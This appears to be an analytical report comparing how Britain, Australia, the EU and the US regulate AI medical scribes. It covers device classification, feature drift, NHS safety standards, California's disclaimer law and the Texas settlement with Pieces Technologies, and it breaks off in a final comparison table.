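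In their joint letter to the NHS, NHS England and the MHRA gave policy reasons for the new guidance. They said the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare had recommended a clear approach proportionate to risk, and cited the government's ambition to make the NHS the most AI-enabled health system in the world. They cited no new findings about the accuracy of summaries.

### The argument from selection

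The Royal College of Physicians published its objection on 31 July 2026. Its main argument has four steps:

1. A summary keeps some of what people said and leaves out the rest.
2. Deciding what to keep means making inferences about what is clinically relevant.
3. Clinicians use the summary when they diagnose, treat and code.
4. So the software supports clinical decisions, whatever its maker calls it.

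The college calls scribes "inference machines" and concludes that they provide decision support "in all but name".

It is hard to dispute that summarising involves selection. Ursin and Salloch (2026), in *The Ethics of AI Scribes as Epistemic Agents*, write that scribes "structure, select, and formulate" clinical information. Vendors advertise this, promising to keep only what is useful under the standard headings of a medical note. Ostherr, Engebretsen and Woods argue in The Lancet that a scribe is more like another clinician in the room than a stenographer, according to Durham University's *Ambient scribes as narrative technologies*. The University of Edinburgh's *AI scribes may fail to capture patients' experiences* reports that a review of 27 articles found that AI summaries tend to favour clinical information, sometimes at the expense of patients' own accounts of illness.

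An obvious objection is that secretaries also select information. A secretary who types up dictation does not, because the doctor has already chosen what matters. A closer comparison for an AI scribe is a human medical scribe, who listens to the consultation and drafts a note for the doctor to edit. Ursin and Salloch describe the human scribe as a "recorder under supervision" and the AI as an agent that selects and rearranges information. But a human scribe also turns a long conversation into a short note, and they concede that clinical notes have always been selective. The objection therefore defeats the claim that selection alone makes a task clinical, since doctors already delegate selection under supervision.

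The comparison with a secretary does not show that software selects as well as a person does. A human scribe's bad habits affect the few doctors who work with that scribe, whereas one language model may draft notes in hundreds of clinics and leave out the same kind of remark in all of them. EMJ's *Doctors Make Better Clinical Notes than AI Scribes* reports on a 2026 study in Annals of Internal Medicine that compared AI and human notes in primary care. The researchers wanted independent assessments of note quality before large-scale use. Whether the comparison with a secretary is reassuring depends on the results of studies like this one.

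Only some selections involve clinical inference, although all this software makes inferences in a statistical sense, including when it turns sound into words. BMJ Group's *AI scribes* reports experts' concern that tools discard sound they treat as inessential before transcription begins. That may cause errors, but it requires no view about the patient's health, and neither does leaving out a chat about parking. But for the breathless patient with the sore knee, deciding whether the breathlessness belongs in the note means deciding whether it might be a sign of disease. The software may omit it without making that assessment, and the next doctor still cannot tell whether a colleague judged the symptom unimportant or the software left it out.

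Ursin and Salloch also discuss an argument by McCoy and colleagues that writing a note is part of clinical reasoning, particularly in complex cases, and that a scribe therefore takes over some of the doctor's thinking. Ursin and Salloch answer that typing is not the same as reasoning, and that less clerical work may free a doctor to listen and think about the diagnosis. They worry more about doctors who stop putting the case together for themselves. Research is needed to find out how many do so, since neither argument establishes this.

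Both sides accept that later clinicians rely on notes, but they disagree about whose judgement those clinicians are relying on. If the doctor reads the draft and puts the breathlessness back, the doctor has decided what the note includes, and the software's draft was only a proposal. If the doctor signs without noticing the omission, the software's selection goes into the record under the doctor's name. The college's argument is therefore stronger if errors often get through review. The Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB), which investigates patient safety in England, thinks this is poorly understood. It opened an investigation into scribes in hospitals on 6 August, and HTN's *Investigation launches into use of ambient voice technology in hospitals* (2026) quotes its finding that national literature has focused more on efficiency than on risk to patients. Mills & Reeve expect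 a report in summer 2027 on how scribes have contributed, or may contribute, to harm in adult acute care.

The last step of the argument, from reliance to decision support, fails under the current British rules because the MHRA distinguishes usefulness from medical purpose. Without that distinction, the word processor on which a doctor types a referral would be a medical device. With the phrase "in all but name", the college comes close to conceding the point.

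But under the MHRA's two-part test, accepting the college's view need not mean regulating every record system as a medical device. The MHRA rated an electronic mental health record as low functionality because it stores what professionals enter and lets them search it, whereas a scribe uses AI to write the entry. A regulator could therefore accept that informing care is a medical purpose and still regulate only software that changes the information in ways users cannot easily check. NHS England took roughly this position in 2025. The rule was coherent, but whether it would be better than the present one depends on how well clinicians check drafts.

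### Marketing and function

The college also objects that similar tools may face different rules depending on how companies market them rather than how they work in practice. The MHRA's own example of two identical scribes supports this objection. One defence is that marketing claims affect how much clinicians rely on a tool. That justifies strict rules for a scribe whose maker makes bold claims, but not the lack of rules for a modestly advertised scribe on which clinicians rely just as heavily.

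Bristows' *New MHRA guidance on regulation of Ambient Voice Technology (AI Scribes)*, written by lawyers who welcome the decision, suggests a partial remedy. On one possible interpretation, the MHRA might treat a maker's failure to limit its scribe's functions to the stated purpose as an implied medical claim, and so be able to regulate the product.

European law may give marketing less weight in deciding whether a product is a medical device. According to York, the EU's Court of Justice recently ruled that claiming to improve patient outcomes does not by itself make a product a device. Some companies in the EU sell scribes as Class I devices, some as Class IIa devices, and others without classing them as devices.

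### Who carries the risk

The Royal College of Physicians' third argument is that when a scribe omits something or contributes to harm, responsibility will now fall more heavily on clinicians and trusts (the organisations that run NHS hospitals). When the college surveyed its members about AI in general in June 2025, 54% had concerns about liability and 73% named the risk of error as their biggest concern.

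If the argument is about who pays compensation, the reversal changed less than the college implies. The 2025 notification already put liability for non-compliant tools on the local trust, practice or clinician, as HSJ reported. Medical Protection (2026), which defends doctors in legal cases, still advises them that they are responsible for the notes.

The argument is stronger when applied to the work of preventing harm. The maker of a registered scribe had a legal duty to monitor it after release. For an unregistered one, the joint letter asks hospital boards to monitor the risks and obtain contractual rights to audit performance, including when the supplier updates the AI model. A large trust may manage that, but a small GP practice probably cannot. In 2025, SSLMCs, which advises GP practices, had already called it unrealistic for each practice to appoint its own clinical safety officer.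 Practitioner-level training for the role cost £475 and places were limited. Suppliers to the NHS still carry some of the burden, because they must verify the safety of their products under a clinical safety standard.

### Whether device status slows useful tools

Supporters of the July decision reply that treating summaries as clinical delays tools that relieve clinicians of paperwork. Bristows says that uncertainty in 2025 slowed adoption in the NHS. York describes how products that the NHS had used for years stopped meeting its requirements without warning or a transition period. Suppliers rushed to write technical files and set up quality systems, and NHS leaders began to doubt the quality of the controls. Some called for an end to self-certification.

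Neither firm measures the delay, and both advise companies in this market. They mainly complain that the requirement was sudden and unclear, which a regulator could avoid by giving notice and a transition period. Device rules were not the only obstacle. Essex LMC blamed uneven access in general practice on slow NHS approval of connections to GP record systems. The 19 suppliers on the registry in January had met the Class I requirement, although smaller companies may have given up. The reply would be much stronger if summarising scribes had needed the outside certification of Class IIa.

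The college answers that under-regulation could slow adoption more in the end. It argues that the greatest benefit will come from scribes that work inside the patient record and help order tests, and that the MHRA's decision could leave the NHS with tools that cannot integrate. The last point does not follow, because device status does not make products compatible, and the joint letter tells NHS organisations to buy scribes that connect to their record systems whatever their legal status. The college is more persuasive when it warns that failures could damage staff and patient confidence and lead to harsher rules. It offers no evidence for this, but the scramble of 2025 shows how disruptive a sudden tightening can be.

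## The view that each feature should be tested and the existing law enforced

Australia's device regulator, the Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA), agrees with the MHRA that a plain summary of a consultation is paperwork. But it examined the country's 12 most widely used scribes and found that eight probably had functions that device law already covers. It holds that Australia needs no new law for scribes, that makers should assess each function separately and comply with device law for any that has a medical purpose, and that it should act against makers who do not. European Union law leads to a similar test, with heavier consequences for a scribe that counts as a device.

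### The Australian test

Under the TGA's guidance, a digital scribe is a medical device if it has a therapeutic purpose. It is likely to have one if it suggests diagnoses, treatments or investigations, triages or monitors patients, or generates clinical conclusions. A scribe is not a device if it only turns the conversation into a written record and adds no clinical content beyond what the health professional stated. The TGA's list of administrative functions is largely similar to the MHRA's exempt examples, and both include summaries and discharge letters.

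GovTech Review's *TGA focusing on the therapeutic use of AI in health care* gives the TGA's older wording, which exempted scribes that transcribe and translate conversations "without performing analysis or interpretation". Summarising fitted that wording badly, because software cannot condense a 20-minute conversation without analysing it to some extent. The current guidance lists summarising as administrative, and its main test is whether the software adds anything. In effect, the TGA has rejected the Royal College of Physicians' argument that selecting what to record is already a clinical judgement.

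The TGA judges a product's purpose from much the same material as the MHRA, and it takes the same view of medical claims, disclaimers and warnings. It also considers how a reasonable user would use the product, given its design, functions and marketing. A claim or a feature alone can therefore make a scribe a device.

This partly answers the college's complaint that marketing decides which rules apply, because a company cannot keep a diagnostic feature outside device law by describing it as something else. But two identical scribes can still have different legal status, as they can in Britain.

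The TGA applies the test function by function, and one product can contain both kinds. These are some of its distinctions:

| Function | Administrative | Medical device |
|---|---|---|
| Referral letters | Passes on what the practitioner said or documented | Adds suggested diagnoses or treatments |
| Clinical codes | Assigns codes for what the practitioner documented | Generates diagnostic conclusions from the codes |
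| Chart summaries | Organises the record without assessing its clinical significance | Selects or interprets entries to generate diagnostic or treatment suggestions |
| Chatbot | Helps the user search, filter or manage information | Produces clinical conclusions that the practitioner had not identified |
| "Insights" | Organises or summarises existing information | Generates diagnoses, tests, treatments or follow-up that the practitioner had not identified |

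The chatbot is the hardest of these to classify. A doctor might ask it when the patient last had a blood test, then ask what could be causing the breathlessness. The same language model answers both questions in the same window, but only answering the second is a device function. A maker that wanted to stay outside device law would have to stop the chatbot from answering the second kind of question, which is harder than leaving out a separate feature.

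Care plans raise a similar problem. Canberra Health Services has chosen a scribe called MedTalk AI for its clinics and emergency departments, as MacAndrew (2026) reported in *Canberra health service pilots Australian built AI scribe*. It drafts notes, referral letters and care plans, and clinicians approve each note before it enters the record. According to MacAndrew, it does not diagnose, triage or recommend treatment. Under the TGA's test, that is true as long as the care plan contains only what the clinician decided. If the software filled a gap in the plan with a usual treatment for the condition, it would be recommending treatment.

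The TGA is stricter about software that summarises the existing record than about software that summarises the conversation. Its example of an exempt discharge letter may draw on the patient's record, but only if the software "does not determine what is relevant" from it. A language model probably could not turn three weeks of hospital entries into a one-page letter without doing that. Read literally, the condition would exclude many tools that draft discharge summaries, even though the TGA lists that task as administrative. For charts, the condition also follows the college's reasoning that picking out what is relevant assigns clinical significance. The TGA does not explain why picking out what is relevant from a conversation is different. The reason may be that the clinician heard the conversation and can check the summary from memory, but the guidance does not make the exemption depend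 on that.

### What the review found

The review grew out of the TGA's July 2025 report, *Clarifying and strengthening the regulation of Medical Device Software including Artificial Intelligence*, which proposed further consultation and compliance work. According to *Vendors want AI scribe clarity, welcome TGA review*, published by the Australian doctors' news site The Medical Republic, the agency said in the report that scribes frequently offered diagnoses and treatment options, which made them devices that needed approval before sale. Software vendors largely welcomed the prospect of clearer guidance, provided it did not stifle innovation.

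The TGA published the results in October 2026. Information Age's *AI medical scribes could face Australian regulatory hurdle* (2026) reports that it identified around 100 suppliers and sent them a voluntary survey, which 40 answered. It then concentrated on the 12 most widely used products, from companies including Heidi, Lyrebird and Microsoft, and sorted them into three groups:

- eight included functions likely to meet the definition of a medical device;
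- two needed more information before the TGA could decide;
- two were unlikely to be devices.

These figures show that device functions are common among the leading products, but the share among all Australian scribes may not be two thirds, because the TGA chose products by popularity. Smaller suppliers may sell simpler scribes, or they may know less about the rules. About 60 suppliers did not answer the survey, which makes it harder to estimate the share across all scribes.

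The review also did not measure how accurate the notes were. Medical Forum's *Is there a need for regulation of AI scribes* explains that the TGA looked at public information and developers' own materials to work out whether products were devices. A scribe judged unlikely to be a device could therefore write worse notes than one of the eight.

It is less clear whether any of the eight was on the Australian Register of Therapeutic Goods, where most devices must appear before sale. Yesil (2026), a doctor who writes about health AI, states in the blog post *AI Scribes Facing Strict Medical Device Rules* that no supplier had registered its software as a device and that vendors had relied on disclaimers, but gives no source. The TGA's remarks support a weaker claim. It said that some suppliers "may not have previously considered" the requirements, and a senior official said in August that some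 companies had deployed scribes that operated as devices without seeking approval.

### How a note-taking product becomes a device

The TGA noted that many of the products it reviewed began as tools for transcription, documentation and administrative tasks. They acquired their device functions later, through feature drift. Suppose a clinic buys a scribe that only summarises. For the patient with the sore knee and the breathlessness, its draft note records both complaints. Updates then add a reminder that the allergy field is empty and a list of the follow-up tasks that the doctor mentioned aloud, both of which are still administrative. The next version proposes a chest X-ray that nobody mentioned, and a later one prepares the order for the doctor to confirm.

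The scribe changes from an administrative tool to a device when it proposes the X-ray. The doctor may hardly notice, because the suggestion appears in the same list as the tasks the doctor dictated. The company may not notice either, because a language model that can list the tests a doctor ordered can usually suggest others, and a developer might add the function by rewriting the model's instructions. The size of the change would not alert anyone that the product now needs approval.

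A one-off classification covers only the version examined, so it misses later changes. A hospital that checked a scribe's status when it signed the contract may be using a different product a year later. The TGA and the MHRA therefore tell developers to reassess a product as it changes. Under the TGA's rules, if an update adds a therapeutic function, the maker must stop supplying the product until it is on the register, remove the function, or show that an exemption applies.

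In August 2025 the agency also told clinicians to "regularly assess" scribes, including when updates might add functions, according to Information Age's *TGA stepping up regulation of AI scribes in healthcare*. A GP can notice a new button, but is unlikely to know that a supplier has changed the model or its instructions.

Drift can also happen without a deliberate new feature. The Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care's *AI safety scenario* (2025), a guide for clinicians, warns that a scribe that suggests a diagnosis or treatment nobody mentioned to the patient may need to be on the register, "even if this was not the original intent of the software". The MHRA in Britain takes a narrower view, that unintended output does not by itself give a product a new purpose. The Commission does not enforce device law, and the TGA's guidance still starts from what the product is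 intended to do. If the Commission is right, a scribe that often hallucinated diagnoses could become a device because of those errors.

### The exemption for decision support

A scribe that suggests diagnoses does not always have to be on the register. Australia exempts some clinical decision support software from registration, and the TGA sets these conditions:

- the software's only purpose is to give a health professional recommendations about preventing, diagnosing or treating disease;
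- it does not replace clinical judgement;
- it does not analyse information that came from another medical device;
- it displays details of how it generated the recommendation.

The maker must also notify the TGA, so the regulator knows the product exists. It must be able to show that the software meets the Essential Principles, Australia's basic requirements for safety and performance. Software that meets all four criteria of the similar American exclusion for decision support is not a device, but exempt software in Australia remains one, and its maker keeps most of a device maker's duties.

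Scribes may have trouble meeting the last condition. Information Age reports that the review found it may not be clear how scribes selected, prioritised or generated the information when they recommend diagnoses or treatments. A product with that problem would not qualify until its maker fixed it. The condition about other devices also matters, because a scribe connected to the patient's record could easily take in readings from a monitor or the output of an image-analysis program.

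### From guidance to enforcement

For the first year, the TGA mostly explained the rules. In its supplier form, *Digital Scribes*, it promised to guide companies through the process where necessary. If a product was probably a device, the agency would invite the company to a meeting, and the company might have to withdraw the scribe or remove the relevant features. In July 2026, a TGA official was still explaining when a digital scribe becomes a medical device, in the presentation *Software and AI compliance and reforms* (Harradine, 2026).

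The approach changed on 3 August, when Tracey Duffy, head of the TGA's product quality division, told a conference in Sydney that the review had "moved into compliance action". The Medical Republic's *TGA flags compliance action on AI scribes as review finds safety concerns* (2026) reports that the action would apply to companies whose scribes operated as devices without approval. Duffy cited scope creep (another name for feature drift), AI that influenced clinicians' decisions, and a lack of transparency. Duffy said that companies lacked controls to monitor their products in use and had not done enough about foreseeable risks.

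Duffy said the existing law was fit for purpose and needed only refinements. The TGA would consider an easier approval process for AI only once there were mechanisms for developers to get feedback from actual use and confirm that their products worked as intended. This weakens the case that registration alone would make scribes safe, because the problem Duffy described arises after release.

Duffy expected that action could follow within 12 months. Neither Information Age nor Yesil, writing in October and November, reports a penalty against any supplier. A health department spokesperson told newsGP, in *Little oversight officials air AI scribe worries*, that the TGA does not comment on its review of individual products, so the public may not learn much in the meantime.

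### The European Union's device rules

The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 also starts from the maker's intended purpose, and its list of medical purposes resembles the British one. The guidance that national regulators use to apply this to software is MDCG 2019-11, which they revised in June 2025. It sets out a sequence of questions, of which three matter most for a scribe:

1. Does the software do more with data than store, archive, transmit or simply search it?
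2. Does it do so for the benefit of individual patients?
3. Does the maker intend it for one of the medical purposes in the Regulation?

A scribe that only summarises meets the first two conditions, since it writes new text about a particular patient, so its status depends on the third. If the maker intends it only to document the consultation, the natural conclusion is that it is not a device, as in Britain and Australia. But the guidance leaves some room for argument. Software that creates or modifies medical information can be a device if a medical purpose governs the change, while changing how data is presented for compatibility or appearance normally does not make it one. A summary does more than reformat a transcript, and someone who agrees with the Royal College of Physicians could argue that choosing the clinically relevant parts serves a medical purpose. This may be one reason companies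 in the EU classify their scribes so differently, as York found.

The choice matters more in the EU than it did in Britain because of Rule 11 in the Regulation's classification rules. Software that provides information used to make diagnostic or treatment decisions is Class IIa, unless those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in health or a surgical intervention (Class IIb), or death or irreversible deterioration (Class III). Software that monitors physiological processes is also at least Class IIa, and all other software is Class I.

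The main reason for calling a summarising scribe a device is that clinicians use its notes to make decisions. Under the EU's Rule 11, the same reason would put it in Class IIa, which requires outside certification. The EU therefore has little room for the compromise NHS England adopted in 2025, when it asked for summarising scribes to have Class I status. A company that declares its scribe to be Class I has to argue that the product has a medical purpose but does not provide information for diagnosis or treatment, which is possible but awkward for a product that writes clinical notes. A scribe that suggests diagnoses would be Class IIa or higher.

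### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 places its main duties on makers of "high-risk" AI. These duties include risk management, record-keeping, human oversight and tests of accuracy. A scribe could count as high-risk in two ways.

A scribe could count as high-risk under the AI Act as a medical device, but only if device law requires an outside body to assess it. A Class IIa scribe would therefore be high-risk, while a Class I scribe whose maker declares its own compliance would not. Because the AI Act generally follows the device classification, a mistake in that classification would also affect how the Act treats the scribe.

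A system can also be high-risk if its use is on a list of sensitive uses. The health-related entries include deciding who is eligible for public healthcare services, pricing health insurance and triaging emergency patients. Writing up a consultation is not on the list, so a scribe that does only that and is not a medical device normally falls outside the high-risk rules.

The Act also has an exemption for AI that only performs a preparatory task for a human assessment. It applies only to the listed uses, so a plain scribe does not need it and a Class IIa scribe cannot use it. It could matter for a tool that summarised emergency calls before a nurse ranked them by urgency, but only if the tool posed no significant risk to people's health, safety or rights and did not profile them. Under EU law, profiling can include automated evaluation of a person's health.

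The Act's high-risk rules were originally due to apply to listed uses from 2 August 2026 and to products such as medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. On either timetable, a Class IIa scribe sold in December 2026 does not yet have to meet the high-risk rules.

### What the feature test leaves out

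Both systems check for something the software has added, such as a suggestion, so neither catches a plain scribe whose note omits a patient's breathlessness. Such an omission may delay a diagnosis as much as a bad recommendation would. The Australian Commission acknowledges that scribes generally lack rigorous evidence of safety and performance, but the TGA's guidance requires no such evidence for a scribe that only summarises.

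Successful enforcement could increase the number of scribes outside device law. A company that learns its insights feature is illegal can apply for registration, which takes work, or switch the feature off. Switching it off returns the product to the administrative category, and the company no longer has a device maker's duty to monitor the notes the scribe still writes. Patients would be safer from unchecked suggestions but would face the same risk of errors in the summaries.

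The Australian campaign group Digital Rights Watch goes further in its report *Off the Record*, calling on the TGA to register scribes as medical devices and enforce the rules against vendors that do not comply. Prictor's conference presentation on the options for Australia includes a lighter device category between full registration and none.

Defenders of the feature test can reply that a regulator with limited staff should concentrate on the functions most likely to cause harm, and that the TGA needed more than a year to examine 12 products. That is a fair point about priorities, but registering every summarising scribe would have given the agency the list of products that it had to assemble through a voluntary survey. One adviser spoke of about 200 scribes on the market, according to The Medical Republic's *How did AI scribes slip through the TGA loophole?*, while the review identified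 around 100 suppliers. Both figures could be right, since some suppliers may sell several products, but the regulator had no register to check them against.

Enforcement also comes late. The TGA reported in July 2025 that scribes were frequently working as medical devices, announced compliance action in August 2026, and expected results by about August 2027. Meanwhile, use among surveyed Australian GPs rose from 22% in 2024 to 40% by late 2025, according to Yesil. Some delay is unavoidable when the regulator checks products after sale instead of before. Companies can also change their software many times during a year-long review.

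Until the TGA acts, clinicians have to judge the products themselves. In a law firm's note, *TGA focusses on digital scribes as medical devices*, Biddle (2025) advises practitioners to consider, before using a scribe, whether it serves a therapeutic purpose and whether it is on the register. Checking the register is only partly useful, because a scribe that is missing from it might be an administrative tool, an exempt device or a device sold illegally. A GP would have to study the product's functions to find out which, and do so again after each update.

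## The view that rules outside device law can cover the gap

On this view, an AI scribe that is exempt from device law is still subject to several other sets of rules. English hospitals are expected to assess the clinical risks of the software they use, and an American state attorney general can pursue a company that exaggerates its scribe's accuracy. Bird & Bird, a law firm that advises suppliers, tells companies selling to the NHS that "There is no compliance-free pathway." Whether these rules adequately replace device law depends on what they require, who checks compliance, and what happens to anyone who ignores them.

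### The English clinical safety standards

Two NHS standards apply to health software whether or not it is a medical device. DCB0129 covers the company that makes the software, and DCB0160 covers the hospital or GP practice that uses it. Both require a clinical safety officer. NHS England's *What is digital clinical safety assurance?* describes this officer as a senior clinician with a current professional registration and training in clinical risk.

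The officer oversees a search for hazards. For each function of the product, the team records in a hazard log what might go wrong, the possible harm, the controls and the remaining risk. For a scribe, one entry might be the omission of a symptom that the patient mentioned in passing. The harm would be a late diagnosis, and the control would probably be the clinician's review of the draft. The team then sets out the evidence in a clinical safety case, a structured argument that the product is safe to release.

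A maker needs only one safety case for each product, but every organisation that uses the product must assess it again for its own setting. DCB0129 also obliges the maker to keep managing risks after it changes the product or hears of an incident (Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues, 2025, *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards*). On paper, these requirements compare well with the Class I status that NHS England demanded of summarising scribes in 2025, which did not require hospitals to assess the risks in their own clinics.

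Compliance is poor, however. In early 2025 Oskrochi and colleagues sent freedom of information requests to 239 NHS organisations in England, and 204 replied. Among the digital tools with usable data, only 17% had safety cases under both standards, and 70% had none on record. The typical hospital trust could show both safety cases for about a quarter of its tools. These figures cover every kind of digital tool, and most date from before NHS England's first guidance on scribes, so scribes may do better. Even so, hospitals evidently do not always write the safety cases the law requires.

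One reason may be that no national body monitors compliance. NHS England does check the record systems in its GP catalogue. According to its *Clinical Safety*, a central team reviews the maker's risk plan, safety case report and hazard log before authorising release. Scribe makers do not need that authorisation to join the supplier registry.

The standards also have limited legal force. NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* explains that NHS bodies must "have regard to" them, which is less than a duty to comply, although Oskrochi and colleagues call them legal requirements. Parliament has since provided for binding standards, which from February 2026 can also apply to IT suppliers. NHS England expects to use these powers when it revises the standards, but has not yet done so. In the 11 focus groups it ran for the review, participants consistently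 found the current means of enforcement insufficient, and every group identified gaps, including the governance of AI.

### Version 3 of the guidance and the supplier registry

Version 3 of NHS England's scribe guidance, published on the same day as the MHRA's document, tells care organisations to complete the DCB0160 work and a data protection assessment, train their staff, and make sure users approve every output before anyone acts on it. A pilot may last up to four months, and the supplier must still meet every requirement during it. Suppliers on the registry must build in safeguards against use beyond the intended purpose, because a user can unintentionally prompt a language model to offer a diagnosis.

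The guidance also asks hospitals to audit their clinical documentation continually and to collect monitoring data independently of the manufacturer. For an ordinary scribe, this is England's nearest equivalent to post-market surveillance, but NHS England does not set a method. Fairweather (2026) points out in *Who audits the AI scribe?* that nobody specifies how many drafts to check, how often, against what reference, or what error rate is acceptable. The recording would be the best reference, but NHS guidance lets organisations delete it after sign-off unless they are keeping it to monitor safety. An auditor may then have only a fluent note and no way to check what the patient said.

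Under Version 3, the manufacturer should also help maintain performance "as part of post-market surveillance requirements". Those requirements apply only to device makers, so for most scribes the hospital would have to secure the same help by contract. The Care Quality Commission, which inspects health services in England, may look at how a hospital trains staff and handles incidents involving AI, but it has no powers over the company that sold the scribe.

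Data protection law adds duties about the recording. Digital Health's *NHSE publishes fresh guidance on safe use of ambient scribes* (2026) reports that organisations do not need explicit consent to use a scribe for a patient's own care, but must be open about it. This duty protects patients from being recorded without their knowledge, but does little about symptoms missing from the note.

These requirements reach suppliers most directly through the registry. To join, a company must pass the Digital Technology Assessment Criteria, the NHS's standard assessment for digital products, which includes DCB0129. It must also show evidence of benefit, as in 2025, and explain how it monitors performance. NHS England's *Ambient Voice Technology Self-Certified Supplier Registry* listed 30 suppliers in October 2026, up from 19 in January. It makes the local NHS organisation responsible for all assurance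 and decisions, and suppliers still certify themselves.

The registry gives England a public list of scribe suppliers, which Australia lacked. NHS England could strengthen it by requiring listed suppliers to meet performance standards. According to Fairweather, the agency has drafted 15 core metrics for suppliers, including hallucination and omission rates, but calls them initial. At present, a supplier could in principle report a high omission rate and stay on the list.

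### American rules for record software and hospitals

The main federal transparency rule for AI in health records is about to disappear. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) runs a voluntary certification programme for record software, and more than 96% of hospitals use certified software, according to National Law Review. Since January 2025, makers of certified software have had to give users 31 facts about any predictive tool they supply with it, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). These "model cards" cover the tool's intended use, training data, known risks, validation and performance, and plans for monitoring. Makers have also had to apply risk management to the tools.

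ONC removed the model cards in its HTI-5 rule, finalised in October 2026. *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements* (Landi, 2026) reported that ONC had significantly scaled back its proposal, dropping 14 of the programme's 60 criteria instead of 34. But the final rule kept the change to AI (Pennic, 2026, *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*). When ONC proposed that change, it cited a lack of demonstrated clinical usefulness, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability*. Most of the rule takes effect on 27 December, 60 days after publication, and a few provisions follow on 1 January 2027 (ONC, 2026, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*).

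Losing the model cards matters less for plain scribes than for scribes that suggest diagnoses. Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) quotes the definition of a predictive tool, which must support decision-making and produce an output that results in "prediction, classification, recommendation, evaluation, or analysis". A scribe maker could argue that a summary of a conversation is none of these. The duty also applied only to tools supplied as part of certified software, as Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026) explains, so a doctor who bought a stand-alone scribe got no model card. The FDA's January 2026 guidance lets some scribes that suggest diagnoses stay outside device law, and their buyers will now lose the model cards as well.

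Hospital accreditation is a possible substitute for device law. The Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, published guidance on AI in September 2025 with the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies. It advises hospitals to set up governance for AI tools, check them for risk and bias, monitor their quality in use, and report safety events confidentially. This covers much of what device law would require after sale, and a hospital could apply it to an administrative tool as easily as to a diagnostic one. But the guidance was voluntary when it appeared, and a hospital could ignore it without losing accreditation.

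### California's disclaimer law

California regulates one kind of administrative AI directly. Under the California Legislature's *AB 3030* (2024), a clinic that uses generative AI to write to patients about clinical matters must state that AI generated the message and explain how to reach a human. The law doesn't cover messages about appointments or bills, according to Morgan Lewis' *California Law Requiring Disclaimers by Healthcare Providers Using GenAI Will Affect Providers* (2024).

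The law also exempts any message that a licensed or certified clinician has read and reviewed. Legislators added this exemption while the bill was in progress, according to an August briefing from the Medical Board of California (2024). It covers the normal use of reply tools, because a doctor or nurse usually approves the draft before it goes out. The patient then has no right to know that software wrote it. Metnick, a health lawyer, reports concern that the exemption could give patients a false sense of security, and advises clinics to make sure that reviewers do not approve drafts without checking them.

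AB 3030 sets no penalties of its own. Duane Morris' *California Passes Novel Law Governing Generative AI Healthcare* notes that a breach leads to the ordinary disciplinary process, which for doctors means the state medical boards. The law places no duty on the company that made the tool, or on a clinic whose scribe writes only to the chart.

AB 3030 and the device exemptions both rely on clinicians to review the AI's output. If a clinician skims and approves a wrong draft, the patient gets no warning, and the product that wrote the draft isn't regulated as a device.

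### The Pieces settlement

The main example of consumer law applied to a documentation tool comes from Texas. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sold generative AI that summarised patients' condition and treatment for hospital staff and drafted notes. At least four major Texas hospitals were sending it patient data in real time. The company advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 per 100,000. In September 2024 the Texas Attorney General said such figures were "likely inaccurate" and might have deceived the hospitals.

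A severe error rate below 1 per 100,000 would be hard to prove even for an excellent product. To have 95% confidence in it, a company would have to check about 300,000 outputs and find no severe errors. The claim also means little until the company defines "severe" and explains whether it counts errors per summary, sentence or fact.

Orrick's *Texas Attorney General Reaches Novel Generative AI Settlement* (2024) quotes the terms of the settlement with Pieces. If Pieces advertises a metric, it must disclose the metric's definition and method of calculation, or retain an independent auditor. It must also tell customers about known or reasonably knowable harmful uses of its products, and describe the model, its intended purpose and its limitations. Hospitals buying a scribe elsewhere in the United States have no general right to that information.

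Pieces paid nothing and denied wrongdoing, and Healthcare Dive reported that the company stood by its error rate. The agreement runs for five years but can end after one, according to HIPAA Journal. In *Novel Settlement Reached in Generative AI Deceptive Trade Practices Healthcare Investigation*, Rangel (2024) expected the state to monitor compliance periodically. Because the agreement is an assurance of voluntary compliance, a breach is prima facie evidence under *Section 17.58* of the Texas Business and Commerce Code that the company has violated the consumer protection law.

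Manatt's *Texas Attorney General Settles Deceptive Marketing Allegations Against Health Care AI Company* argues that states can act without waiting for new legislation, and the case supports that view. It also shows the limits of consumer law, because the attorney general objected to what Pieces claimed about its errors, and the settlement does not require the company to make fewer of them. The state would have had a much weaker case against a competitor with a worse product and no published error rate. As with the MHRA's two identical scribes, whether the rules apply depends on the company's marketing.

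Later cases about scribes have mostly concerned the recording, and none appears to have been about accuracy, as the Texas action was. Medical Daily's *AI Scribes Are Now Recording Millions of Doctor Visits* (2026) describes a lawsuit accusing Sharp HealthCare of recording patients without proper consent. *Wiretapping class action targets AI in the doctor's office* (O'Brien, November 2026) reports a similar claim under Pennsylvania's wiretapping law. *Children's hospital sued for allegedly sharing patient conversations to train AI model* (Van Alstin) covers another lawsuit, against a Dayton hospital whose vendor allegedly used recordings to improve its products.

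These suits could make hospitals more careful about consent and vendors more careful about what they keep. They could also encourage both to delete audio sooner, which would make errors in the notes harder to find. Patients may not be able to get the audio even if it is kept. A Washington judge ruled in 2026 that exam-room recordings serve an administrative purpose, much like a doctor's handwritten jottings, according to the American Medical Association's *Patients don’t have right to ambient AI recordings, court says*.

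State attorneys general can make companies pay when patient data leaks. Smalley (2026), in *Medical services company settles with 4 states over 2023 hack*, reports that a medical transcription business agreed to pay $300,000 over a breach that exposed more than 13 million people's data, and will owe another $9.7 million if it does not improve its security. A scribe maker whose product leaves allergies out of notes faces no comparable payment unless an injured patient sues.

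### Which device duties these rules replace

The table compares these rules with four duties that device law can place on a manufacturer.

| Rules | Evidence before sale | Incident reporting | Surveillance | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCB0129 and DCB0160 | Safety cases by maker and user, rarely checked nationally | Incident logs | Both must reassess risks, by their own methods | None |
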